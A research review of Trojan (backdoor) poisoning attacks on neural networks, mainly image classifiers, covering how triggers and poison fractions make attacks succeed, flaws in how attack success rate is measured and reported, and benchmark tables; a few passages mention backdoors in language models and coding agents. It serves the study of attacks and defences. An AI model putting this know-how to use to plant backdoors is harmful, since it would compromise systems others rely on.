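# Why Trojan attacks on neural networks succeed unevenly, and the search for a theory of how they work

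## What a Trojan attack is and how its success is measured

A Trojan attack, also called a backdoor attack, plants a hidden behaviour, the backdoor, in a neural network. The network handles ordinary inputs as its owner expects, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it produces an output the attacker chose in advance. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) describes the attacker's two aims. Triggered inputs must produce the chosen output, and accuracy on all other inputs must stay as high as in a clean model, since a drop would reveal the attack.

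Trojan attacks are possible because most people who use a neural network don't control every step of making it. They gather training data from the web, pay another company to train the model, or download a finished one, and an attacker can tamper at any of these points. Poisoning the training data is the most intensively studied route, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

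### One attack from start to finish

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, attacked a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network reached 99.5% accuracy when trained normally on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of the digits 0 to 9. To attack it, they copied randomly chosen training images, added one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave each copy a false label, such as 5 for an image of a 1. They then trained the network on the original images and the altered copies together, without changing its architecture (the layout of its layers). At test time, the network classified an ordinary 1 correctly but classified the same image as a 5 when it had the bright pixel.

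Gu and colleagues repeated this for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. Errors on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and for some pairs they fell slightly. On images with the pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's chosen answer at most 0.09% of the time, with the highest failure rate when the attack was meant to make it read a 1 as a 5. In some cases, the researchers had to change the step size or the number of images per training step before training would converge.

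A network learns such a rule because of how training works. A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds a constant and applies a fixed non-linear function. The last layer gives a probability for each class. The loss measures how far those probabilities are from the label. The most common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss on the training set.

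A 1 labelled as a 5 has a high loss at first, because its strokes look like those of every other 1. If training lowered that loss by changing how the network responds to strokes, the network would get thousands of correctly labelled 1s wrong. Training can instead use the bright pixel in the corner. Gu and colleagues had checked that this corner is always dark in clean images, so weights that respond to it can lower the loss on the poisoned copies without affecting the clean images. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, add that the usual training updates give more weight to inputs the network currently gets wrong, which helps explain how a few mislabelled images can have a large effect.

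### Triggers, labels and the poison fraction

The corner patch, known as BadNets, is still a standard baseline, and two other hand-designed triggers often appear beside it. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the one that later papers call Blended. It lays a faint image, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, over the whole picture by taking a weighted average of the two. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) instead warps the whole picture slightly, in the same way every time. Human inspectors mistook 38.6% of the warped images for clean ones, compared with 8.7% of the images with patches. All three attacks are heuristic, meaning that their inventors chose the trigger and its settings by intuition or trial rather than deriving them from a theory of when the attack would work.

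Theorists usually simplify the trigger to an addition. An image is a list of pixel values, so it can be treated as a point x in a space with one dimension per value. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, write a triggered input as x + αv, where the unit vector v is the trigger direction and α is the trigger strength. This is exact when the trigger is a bright pixel in a corner that is always dark. It only approximates Blended, because a weighted average also dims the original picture. It fits WaNet badly, because the same warp changes different pictures in different ways, so a theorem about x + αv may not apply to it.

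The poison fraction π is the share of training data that the attacker has altered, but papers calculate it differently. Seddik and Seddik divide by the size of the source class, the class whose images get the trigger. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, divide by the size of the whole training set. With two classes of equal size, 5% by the first definition is 2.5% by the second. The fractions used also vary widely. Gu and colleagues reported success on MNIST with 10% of the training set poisoned, while Chen and colleagues' Blended attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in a face-recognition system with 115 poisoned images among about 600,000, or roughly 0.02%.

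All the attacks described so far use dirty-label poisoning, in which the poisoned images carry the wrong label. Anyone who looked through the training data might notice this. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. Turner and colleagues first tried adding an ordinary patch to target-class images, but this mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one choice of target. A network can already recognize a bird by its beak and wings, so a bird image labeled "bird" has a low loss, and training on it does little to make the network rely on the patch. The attack started to work once they distorted the images enough to make them hard for a network to classify, though a person would still call them birds. Clean-label attacks still generally need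 a higher π and succeed less often than dirty-label attacks, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024).

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Most attack papers report two numbers. Let f(x) be the class that the attacked model gives to input x, y the true class, t the target class, and T(x) the input with the trigger on it. Clean accuracy (ACC) and attack success rate (ASR) are then:

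ACC = (number of clean test inputs with f(x) = y) ÷ (number of clean test inputs)

ASR = (number of test inputs with y ≠ t and f(T(x)) = t) ÷ (number of test inputs with y ≠ t)

ACC means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of the same network after clean training. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a standard image network without any attack and got 93.65% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but only 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. An attacked version of this network that scores 58% on Tiny ImageNet has therefore lost no accuracy.

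CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 in each class. Suppose the target class is "bird". The 1,000 real birds can't show whether the attack worked, since "bird" is the right answer for them. So the experimenter puts the trigger on the other 9,000 images, and if the model classifies 8,100 of them as birds, ASR is 8,100 ÷ 9,000, or 90%.

If the 1,000 bird images are left in by mistake, all of them will probably still be classified as birds, and the figure becomes 9,100 ÷ 10,000, or 91%, which hardly matters. The mistake matters much more when the attack fails. If a model is right 95% of the time in every class and the trigger does nothing, the model gets 450 of the 9,000 non-bird images wrong. If those errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 50 of them are classified as birds, for an ASR of 0.6%. Including the real birds adds 950 more and raises the ASR to 10%, so a trigger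 with no effect appears to have a weak one. With only two classes, the same mistake would give an ASR of 50%.

| Non-bird images that come out as "bird" | Birds left out (correct) | Birds left in | Birds left out of the successes but kept in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (the trigger does nothing) | 0.6% | 10% | 0.5% or less |
| 4,500 | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 8,100 | 90% | 91% | 81% |
| 9,000 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

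Published definitions differ in these ways. Turner and colleagues exclude the target class. *Partial train and isolate, mitigate backdoor attack* (2024) also excludes it, to avoid errors. The formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues covers the whole test set. *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) uses the definition in the last column, under which a perfect attack on CIFAR-10 scores 90%. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) is stricter than any of these. It counts only non-target inputs that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added, which also excludes the 50 accidental birds.

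Sometimes a reader cannot tell whether the target class was left in when ASR was measured. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a platform for comparing attacks, defines ASR only as successful trials divided by total trials. With a small, faint trigger, one of its attacks scored 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. An attack that had no effect would score almost exactly the same if the target class were left in. So would a trigger that spread the model's answers evenly over all the classes, so we can't tell from the scores alone which happened.

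### Boundaries, directions and features

A classifier divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each class, and the decision boundary is the surface between them. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It computes a score w·x + c, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and predicts the target class if the score is positive and the other class if it is negative. The trigger changes the score by α(w·v), which is the same amount for every image, and the attack succeeds on an image when this change is enough to make a negative score positive. The poisoned data must therefore tilt w far enough towards v. Flynn and colleagues call the quantity w·v the trigger alignment. In a deep network the boundary is curved and the effect of the trigger varies from image to image, but it still helps to think of a trigger as pushing images across a boundary.

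Data also vary more in some directions than in others. In MNIST, the pixels near the middle vary a great deal from one image to the next, while the corner pixel does not vary at all. The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each pixel and a measure of how much each pair of pixels rises and falls together. For any unit vector v, the variance of the data along v is vᵀΣv. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular axes of the data cloud, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. A low-variance direction is an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue. The bright corner pixel lies along one whose eigenvalue is zero in the clean data. Most low-variance directions are less obvious and are more like a fine checkerboard, which is rare in photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Flynn and colleagues argue that a classifier has little signal along such directions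 to resist a trigger, and that the boundary therefore shifts most easily there.

The earlier layers of a deep network turn an image into internal features, numbers that respond to things like edges, textures and shapes, and the last layer separates the classes using these features rather than raw pixels. Training can reshape the features, which is called feature learning, or it can leave them almost unchanged and adjust only how much each one counts. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named the second case lazy training. In this case, the weights move so little that the network behaves throughout training like a linear approximation of itself around its starting point. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, treats the two cases as the ends of a single scale, set by how much training changes the activity of the hidden layers.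 *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) describes that change as "vanishingly small" at the lazy end.

A lazily trained network can only reweight the features it started with, so it cannot form a new feature that responds to a Trojan trigger, as a feature-learning network can. Much of the mathematics assumes lazy training because it makes a network behave approximately like a linear model, which is far easier to analyse. Practical image networks probably don't train lazily, since Chizat and colleagues found that forcing them to do so made them perform worse.

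ACC and ASR measure whether an attack worked, but not why. To investigate why, a researcher can keep the poison fraction and the labelling rule fixed and vary one other factor: the dataset, the trigger, the architecture or the training method.

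## The complaint that attack papers report success without explaining it

Researchers have complained since at least 2020 that papers on Trojan attacks report high scores without explaining them. In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) wrote that the factors behind an attack's success "are not yet well understood". The usual account was that a network picks up the strong correlation between the trigger and the attacker's label, but they added that "little is known beyond this intuition".

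The intuition is probably right, but it doesn't distinguish the attacks that work from the ones that fail. In Turner and colleagues' first clean-label attempt, every patched image had the target label, and the attack still mostly failed.

Intuitions about backdoors can also be wrong. Grosse and colleagues found, on small pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10, that random noise rarely changed a network's answer for triggered images. Several researchers at the time had suspected that a backdoor is a kind of shortcut from one class to another. On one reading, a triggered image still sits close to images of its true class, so a little noise should easily change the answer. Grosse and colleagues tested this by adding noise to each image 250 times and summarising the resulting classes as an entropy, W = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of noisy copies that the network puts in class k. W is zero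 if all 250 copies get the same class, and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two. W was lower for more successful backdoors.

Four years later, Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, began their list of the field's limitations with "We cannot explain why Trojans can be injected into the model completely." They added that there was no good method for generating attacks systematically. They do offer a partial explanation, based on a theorem that a network with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function, and on the many neurons with no obvious role, which an attacker could use. This makes it plausible that a network can contain a backdoor, but the theorem applies equally to networks in which an attack fails.

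Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, call most attacks "engineering-driven rather than theory-driven". They describe researchers who treat the decision boundary as a black box, try triggers until one works, and report the result. They think this leads attackers to poison more data than they need and to tune triggers that seldom work on other models. They also have a reason to make earlier work look crude, because they are promoting their own attack, which is based on a theory about the sparse regions near the boundary.

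One of their figures supports the complaint. They give 7% as the smallest poison fraction at which BadNets passes 90% ASR, but *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% ASR on CIFAR-10 with 0.3%. The two groups may have used different patches, datasets or training settings. Without a theory of the attack, researchers can only find out which difference matters by running more experiments.

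### What the two scores leave out

Two models can have the same ACC and ASR and work differently inside. Tajalli and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks attacked with BadNets and with DFBA, which edits the weights of a trained network directly instead of poisoning its data. ACC was 94.5% for BadNets and 94.3% for DFBA, and ASR was 100% for both. The researchers then measured how much the trigger changed the output of each filter in the last convolutional layer, where each small filter scans for one pattern. The largest change was 3.9 for BadNets and 413 for DFBA, which puts its backdoor into a single filter per layer.

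DFBA is an extreme case, because its designers chose where in the network the backdoor would go. But the measurement also varied within BadNets. It was 3.9 when the researchers poisoned 5% of the data and 8.0 when they poisoned 0.3%, although ASR was 100% both times and ACC differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

Internal differences like these can matter to a defender. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes earlier work on two such properties, orthogonality (roughly, how independently a network learns the backdoor and its ordinary task) and linearity (roughly, how close its response to the trigger is to linear). Existing defences did worst against attacks that were low in either property.

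A model can give the attacker's output for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports a search for new patterns that would make a backdoored model assign inputs to the target class. Image networks also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and such a search may find one of those instead of the backdoor. The paper therefore warns that "high ASR alone does not guarantee exploitation of the backdoor mechanism".

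ASR also doesn't measure what happens when the trigger is slightly wrong. In the 2017 paper that introduced Blended, Chen and colleagues proposed a third metric, the success rate with an incorrect trigger, which should be 0%. It didn't become standard, and *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023), a survey of attacks on language models, found that most studies used only ASR and clean accuracy.

*MuTRAP* (2025) attacks language models that plan tasks for robots, using several trigger words at once. Models trained with heuristic triggers also gave the malicious response to unrelated words up to 71.6% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for models trained with optimised triggers. A model that responds this way to unrelated words has learned a much looser rule than the attacker intended, and nobody could tell this from its attack success rate.

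The scores also don't predict how well an attack will work on another dataset. Adap-Patch is a patch attack designed to keep a network's internal features for poisoned images close to those for clean ones. Tajalli and colleagues measured its ASR at 92.2% on CIFAR-10 with a poison fraction of 0.3%, but at less than 3% on each of three other datasets. ACC did not reflect this difference, since it stayed within one percentage point of the clean network's on all four. Even on CIFAR-10, raising the poison fraction to 5% cut ASR to 30.1%.

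### How failed attacks drop out of the record

Learning why attacks fail requires records of failures, which some studies discard. In *MISA*, Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021) built a detector for triggered images. To test it, they trained attacked networks on four datasets and kept only the 409 with an ASR of about 90% or higher. Their table of models omits the ones they dropped. It lists 108 networks with fixed triggers for MNIST and only 52 for CIFAR-10, although they poisoned 1% of the images in both. Perhaps the attack failed more often on CIFAR-10, or perhaps they trained fewer networks there.

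The practice, or something close to it, continues. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, tested a detector on more than 6,000 backdoored models made with 21 kinds of attack. They report that all of these had high ACC and ASR, "ensuring valid attack implantation", but they give no cut-off with this statement, so it is unclear whether they excluded failed models or had none to exclude.

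A study of detection can reasonably exclude models in which the backdoor never formed, since it would be unfair to count them against the detector. But it is a mistake to treat the remaining models as a fair sample of how attacks behave.

Tajalli and colleagues published their failures, so we can see how filtering out low success rates would have changed their results. They tested 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poison fraction on ResNet-18, a standard image network, and a cut-off at 90% ASR would remove 34 of them. The table shows the effect on five of the attacks, each run on four datasets at a higher and a lower poison fraction. Narcissus and Grond are clean-label attacks.

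| Attack | Average ASR over all 8 runs | Runs with ASR of 90% or more | Average ASR over those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.6% | 7 | 99.1% |
| Blended | 92.4% | 5 | 98.5% |
| Narcissus | 75.0% | 4 | 99.2% |
| Grond | 60.5% | 1 | 92.9% |
| Adap-Patch | 31.8% | 1 | 92.2% |

Adap-Patch looks almost as reliable as BadNets after filtering, but in the full results its average attack success rate (ASR) is about a third of BadNets'. The filter removes most of the variation that a theory of attack success would need to explain.

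Including failed attacks in the results can also mislead readers if nobody marks them as failures. Tajalli and colleagues studied stealth, meaning how much of a trace an attack leaves in the images and in the network's features and weights. They warn that a small trace may mean either that the backdoor is well hidden or that the network never learned it.

In one example from their own data, a model looked stealthy because it had hardly any backdoor. Its change in filter output was 0.39, the smallest in their ResNet-18 comparison, and its ASR was only 1%. The attack was BppAttack, which makes tiny changes to an image's colour values, applied to Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, with 0.3% of the data poisoned. When they poisoned 5% of the data, ASR rose to 73.6% and the change in filter output to 59.2.

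They handled this by ranking the attacks three times, first with all 76 combinations, then without the 15 that had an ASR below 60%, and finally without the 25 below 80%. For each kind of trace, the same attack left the smallest one in all three rankings, though under the strictest filter two of these three attacks had only one run each left. This seems much better than an unreported cut-off, since readers can see both the failures and how much they affect the rankings.

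Similar problems affect research on defences. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defence papers and ran more than 3,000 experiments. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

The results changed a great deal with the test setup. A defence called PDB kept accuracy (ACC) at about 99% on MNIST and brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 10%, but it failed completely on ImageNet-1K. Metasift did well on ImageNet-1K, where ASR fell to 1% or less and ACC stayed between roughly 66% and 80%, but on CIFAR-100 it reduced ACC to around 12%, which makes the network useless. Even ten repeats with the same attack, dataset and network gave widely varying ASR for more than half of the defences.

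Many of the 183 papers also omit the attack's ASR without any defence, so a low ASR with a defence may mean either that the defence worked or that the attack never did. In their own experiments, Abad and colleagues tested AdvDoor, an attack whose trigger is a computed pattern of small changes to the whole image. With no defence in place, its ASR was below 6% on MNIST, between 96% and 100% on CIFAR-100, and almost zero on ImageNet-1K. They report these numbers in an appendix but leave ineffective attacks out of some of their charts.

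The preference for high scores probably affects which attacks people design. According to *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), attack designers usually try to make ASR as high as possible, and this has influenced how other researchers build and test defences. So researchers mostly build and test defences against backdoors with strong and consistent effects.

### When one working attack is enough

Much of this criticism has a good answer. Gu and colleagues wanted to show that people who outsource the training of a network may get one back with a backdoor in it. A single working example proves that this can happen, even if no one can say why the attack worked. Likewise, one attack that gets past a defence refutes the claim that the defence stops every attack. A real attacker might well try triggers until one works, so it makes sense for defenders to worry about the best result an attacker can get.

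I think this reply works for claims about what is possible. It doesn't help with claims that one attack is stronger than another, that a defence is reliable, or that a result on CIFAR-10 is evidence about the risk to a medical system.

 

Whether an attacker can tolerate failed attempts depends on their access. Someone who trains a network for a client can test the trigger and try again. But someone who slips poisoned images into data on the web usually can't watch the training and may get only one attempt, so the chance of failure matters to them, as it does to anyone estimating the risk.

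Some attack designers accept this complaint. *Kerkoporta* (2026), which presents an attack on AI coding agents, states that a useful account of an attack "must go beyond demonstrating that it can succeed in a single configuration". Its experiments therefore vary the poison fraction and model size, and test whether the backdoor needs the proposed training mechanism to form.

### What an explanation would have to do

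An explanation has to name a cause that researchers can measure, preferably before they train the attacked model. The smoothness that Grosse and colleagues found goes along with success, but they measured it in networks that had already learned the backdoor, so it could be an effect of success rather than a cause. They also found that other artificial patterns produce it. The variance of the data along the trigger direction is a better candidate in this respect, because researchers can calculate it from the clean dataset before any attack.

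The explanation also has to predict failures. If it would fit failed attacks as well as successful ones, no experiment can count against it. With a useful theory, researchers would identify a trigger, dataset or network for which ASR should be low, then run that attack and publish the result either way. Flynn and colleagues, for example, predict that success should rise to a peak and then fall as the trigger in the training data gets stronger.

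Finally, the explanation has to hold in settings that weren't used to build it. A theory fitted to ten attacks on CIFAR-10 should also predict which of them will work on another dataset or architecture. Flynn and colleagues derived their prediction for linear and other simple classifiers, using artificial data drawn from bell-shaped distributions, and then saw the same general pattern in ResNet-18. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a numerical match, and it doesn't show how strong a trigger has to be before success starts to fall in a deep network.

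## How success varies with the dataset and the trigger

Changing the trigger or dataset can take an attack from near-certain success to complete failure. Pang and colleagues measured this for eight attacks using TrojanZoo, the platform they released in 2020. For each setting, they built ten attacked models and tested each on 100 triggered images. When they varied trigger size and transparency, they also controlled how long each attack trained so that no model lost more than 3% of its clean accuracy.

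### Size and transparency

Trigger size made little difference to most attacks. On CIFAR-10, enlarging an 80% transparent patch from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels raised their ASR by less than 10%. The exception was Reflection Backdoor, whose trigger imitates the reflection of another picture. Its ASR rose by over 30%, perhaps because a larger patch leaves more room for the reflection.

Transparency mattered much more. The ASR of most attacks fell sharply once a 3×3 patch was more than about 60% transparent. It barely fell for Latent Backdoor, which trains the network so that triggered images get internal features like those of the target class, or for IMC, which adjusts the trigger and the network together. When Pang and colleagues added IMC's joint adjustment to BadNets, ASR with a 90% transparent patch rose by over 60% compared with a fixed pattern, so a faint trigger can still work if the attacker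 can tune it.

The trigger strength α depends on both size and transparency. A 5×5 patch changes 6.25 times as many pixels as a 2×2 patch, which multiplies α by 2.5 (the square root of 6.25) if each pixel changes by the same amount. Lowering a patch's transparency from 80% to 50% also multiplies α by 2.5. But lowering the transparency helped most attacks far more than enlarging the patch did, so α alone can't predict ASR. Enlarging the patch also changes the trigger's direction v, and this experiment doesn't show how much that matters.

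Trigger size mattered far more in a 2023 study by Abad and colleagues. They put solid square patches, with sides 4%, 6% or 8% as long as the image's, on images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training set. They used four architectures, ran every experiment five times, and report 11,120 backdoored models in total.

In ResNet-152, a black corner patch with π = 1% had an ASR of 40% when its side was 6% of the image's, and over 90% when it was 8%. In the older AlexNet, a white corner patch on MNIST had an ASR of about 10% at the two smaller sizes and up to 80% at the largest. Abad and colleagues conclude that size affects ASR more than the poison fraction does. The comparison is reasonably fair, since they varied both the patch's area and π by a factor of four.

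Trigger size may have mattered so much more here than in TrojanZoo because Abad and colleagues used transfer learning. They took networks already trained on ImageNet and retrained mainly the last layers. If the early layers can't change, a small patch may have to disturb existing features, and a larger patch can do this more easily. The range of sizes doesn't explain the difference, since Pang and colleagues varied the area by more.

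### Colour and position

The best colour for a trigger depends on the part of the image it covers. In Abad and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, black patches in the corners mostly failed, while white ones worked. The corners of MNIST images are already black, so a black patch there has an α close to zero.

Colour also mattered on CIFAR-10, though the reason is less obvious there. With the smallest patch and π = 0.5%, GoogLeNet, another standard image network, had an ASR of 10% with a black patch and almost 90% with a white one. The two patches were in different corners, but the choice of corner made no noticeable difference on this dataset.

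The effect of position reversed between datasets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small patches did equally well in any corner and worse in the middle. On Tiny ImageNet, patches worked in the middle, but those in the corners mostly had an ASR of around 0%, and the best of them, a large green one, reached only 40%.

Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because objects in Tiny ImageNet are less often centred. That would explain why a patch in the middle no longer competes with the object, as it does when it covers an MNIST digit, but not why patches in the corners fail. Patches can still work on Tiny ImageNet. In Tajalli and colleagues' experiments, BadNets reached 94.0% there with only 0.3% of the data poisoned. They trained their networks from scratch, so the failures in the 2023 study may have been due more to its frozen layers than to the photographs.

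Triggers that cover the whole image did worse than patches under transfer learning. Abad and colleagues tested WaNet and SSBA, which adds a faint pattern that differs for each image. With π = 2%, the best ASR was 59% for WaNet and 90% for SSBA, compared with 99% for BadNets. With π = 0.5%, ASR never exceeded 12% for WaNet or 50% for SSBA.

### From CIFAR-10 to larger photographs

Pang and colleagues compared datasets as well as triggers. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) they reported for five attacks. Their "ImageNet" is a ten-class subset whose photographs are 224×224 pixels, compared with 32×32 in both CIFAR sets.

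| Attack | CIFAR-10, 3×3 patch, 80% transparent | CIFAR-100, same patch | ImageNet subset, 7×7 patch, 80% transparent | ImageNet subset, 3×3 patch, opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 64.5% | 11.4% | 90.0% |
| Patch at random positions | 11.5% | 23.4% | 11.4% | 82.8% |
| Reflection Backdoor | 52.1% | 42.8% | 11.2% | 94.6% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100% | 97.8% | 11.4% | 97.4% |
| IMC | 100% | 98.8% | 96.6% | 98.4% |

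One proposed explanation for the drop in attack success from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 is that forcing images from every class into one is harder when there are more classes. This is plausible, but comparing these two datasets can't confirm it, because they also differ in the number of images per class. Both have 50,000 training images, so CIFAR-100, with ten times as many classes, has a tenth as many images in each. In addition, the attack that puts its patch at random positions did better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

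The drop in attack success rate (ASR) from ten classes to a hundred may also be partly an artefact of how ASR was calculated. If the calculation included images that already belonged to the target class, which inflates ASR more with ten classes than with a hundred, the real BadNets gap is about 5 percentage points instead of 7.9.

The number of classes can't explain the sharp drop in success on the ImageNet subset, which has as many classes as CIFAR-10. Most attacks with a faint patch scored 11% or 12% on the subset, about what a trigger with no effect would score if images already in the target class were counted. The patch covered a smaller share of the picture, 0.1% instead of 0.9%. But BadNets reached 90.0% with an opaque 3×3 patch that covered only 0.02%. Attacks can therefore succeed with a tiny patch on a large photograph or a faint patch on a small one, but most failed when the patch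 was both tiny and faint.

Pang and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a network trained on the ImageNet subset, then reused its feature layers for CIFAR-10. BadNets still had an ASR of 77.0%, while Latent Backdoor fell to 10.0%. The researchers suggest that the stronger attacks fit the trigger and the network so closely to the original data that little of the backdoor still works on the new dataset.

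### The 2026 benchmarks

Tajalli and colleagues' October 2026 comparison covers more recent attacks. The table gives their full ASR results for ResNet-18, with the result at the higher poison fraction (normally 5% of the training set) before the slash and the result at the lower one (normally 0.3%) after it. DFST changes the style of the whole picture, and Adap-Blend is the counterpart of Adap-Patch for Blended triggers.

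| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 94.0 | 100 / 86.7 |
| Blended | 99.8 / 94.8 | 99.7 / 88.6 | 99.4 / 84.2 | 98.9 / 73.5 |
| WaNet | 98.5 / 95.3* | 99.8 / 91.7 | 99.9 / 87.9 | 97.2 / 61.0 |
| BppAttack | 99.8 / 69.5* | 99.9 / 88.0 | 98.4 / 4.7 | 73.6 / 1.0 |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1 / 92.2 | 66.7 / 3.0 | 41.6 / 0.3 | 20.2 / 0.6 |
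| Adap-Blend | 53.9 / 87.9 | 90.6 / 82.0 | 96.4 / 81.6 | 94.9 / 54.4 |
| DFST | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.9 | 100 / 99.8 | 99.5 / 99.7 |
| Narcissus | 100 / 98.9 | 70.9† / 33.1 | 98.8† / 99.0 | 86.1 / 13.6 |
| Grond | 92.9 / 76.6 | 58.7† / 43.5 | 76.3† / 74.3 | 60.2 / 1.8 |
| DFBA (no poisoned data) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

*π = 2%, because these attacks are hard to learn at lower fractions. †π = 0.7% on CIFAR-100 and 0.4% on Tiny ImageNet, because a clean-label attack can alter only the target class.

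With 5% poison, BadNets, Blended, WaNet and DFST worked almost perfectly on every dataset. The dataset mattered more at 0.3%, where all nine attacks that poison data did worse on Imagenette, which has ten classes, than on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. If extra classes make an attack harder, something else about Imagenette must outweigh that effect.

Imagenette differs in at least two other ways. Its pictures are larger, at 80×80 pixels, and it has only about 9,500 training images. A poison fraction of 0.3% is therefore about 28 images, compared with 150 in either CIFAR set. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, had warned that success at a fixed poison fraction can depend strongly on the size of the dataset. Tajalli and colleagues changed image size and dataset size together, so we can't tell from their results which one made Imagenette harder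 to attack.

The triggers also varied between datasets. Narcissus's trigger was about three times as strong on Tiny ImageNet as on the other three datasets (the largest change to any pixel at test time was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19). That may explain why it reached 99.0% on Tiny ImageNet at π = 0.3% but only 33.1% on CIFAR-100. Grond's trigger was about twice as strong on Tiny ImageNet as elsewhere. Adap-Patch's patches covered a smaller share of the image there, because they stayed about the same size in pixels as on CIFAR although the images had four times the area. Tajalli and colleagues measured these trigger sizes for their study of stealth. The differences make some of the apparent effects of the dataset impossible to interpret.

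Each figure in the table also comes from a single training run, so it depends partly on chance. Tajalli and colleagues reran four attacks on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The ASR of BadNets, Blended and BppAttack varied by less than half a percentage point, but WaNet's ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. WaNet's drop from 91.7% on CIFAR-100 to 61.0% on Imagenette could therefore be mostly due to chance. Changing the target class altered ASR by less than one percentage point for all four attacks.

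A second benchmark, from May 2026, shows more clearly that the dataset's effect grows as the poison fraction shrinks. *DSA* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) tested seven attacks with 5%, 1% and 0.5% of the training set poisoned. One dataset was GTSRB, which contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. WaveAttack hides its trigger in the fine detail of the image, and DSA, the paper's own attack, tries to move triggered images to places where clean data are sparse.

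| Attack (ASR in % at π = 5 / 1 / 0.5%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 / 96.7 / 96.1 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 98.2 / 97.2 / 99.0 | 100 / 100 / 99.8 |
| Blended | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 97.4 / 92.0 | 97.2 / 95.3 / 93.2 | 100 / 97.2 / 91.6 |
| SSBA | 100 / 100 / 100 | 98.1 / 84.1 / 48.3 | 96.4 / 91.7 / 86.2 | 99.9 / 86.3 / 50.2 |
| BppAttack | 96.4 / 14.0 / 9.9 | 98.3 / 12.8 / 5.1 | 97.1 / 43.9 / 10.4 | 93.4 / 8.7 / 1.7 |
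| Adap-Blend | 99.2 / 96.3 / 92.8 | 95.4 / 92.7 / 93.6 | 98.4 / 96.8 / 94.7 | 100 / 98.7 / 95.5 |
| WaveAttack | 99.7 / 100 / 99.9 | 100 / 99.8 / 100 | 100 / 99.8 / 100 | 93.6 / 90.8 / 91.2 |
| DSA | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 97.8 | 99.1 / 99.5 / 98.7 | 100 / 99.9 / 98.4 |

At a 5% poisoning rate, every attack succeeds more than 93% of the time on every dataset. At 0.5%, SSBA's success rate ranges from 48.3% on CIFAR-10 to 100% on MNIST. The networks may explain some of this difference, because Wang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and Swin-L, a large transformer, on Tiny ImageNet. Only CIFAR-10 and GTSRB share a network, and SSBA succeeded more often on GTSRB, which has more classes (86.2%, compared with 48.3% on CIFAR-10).

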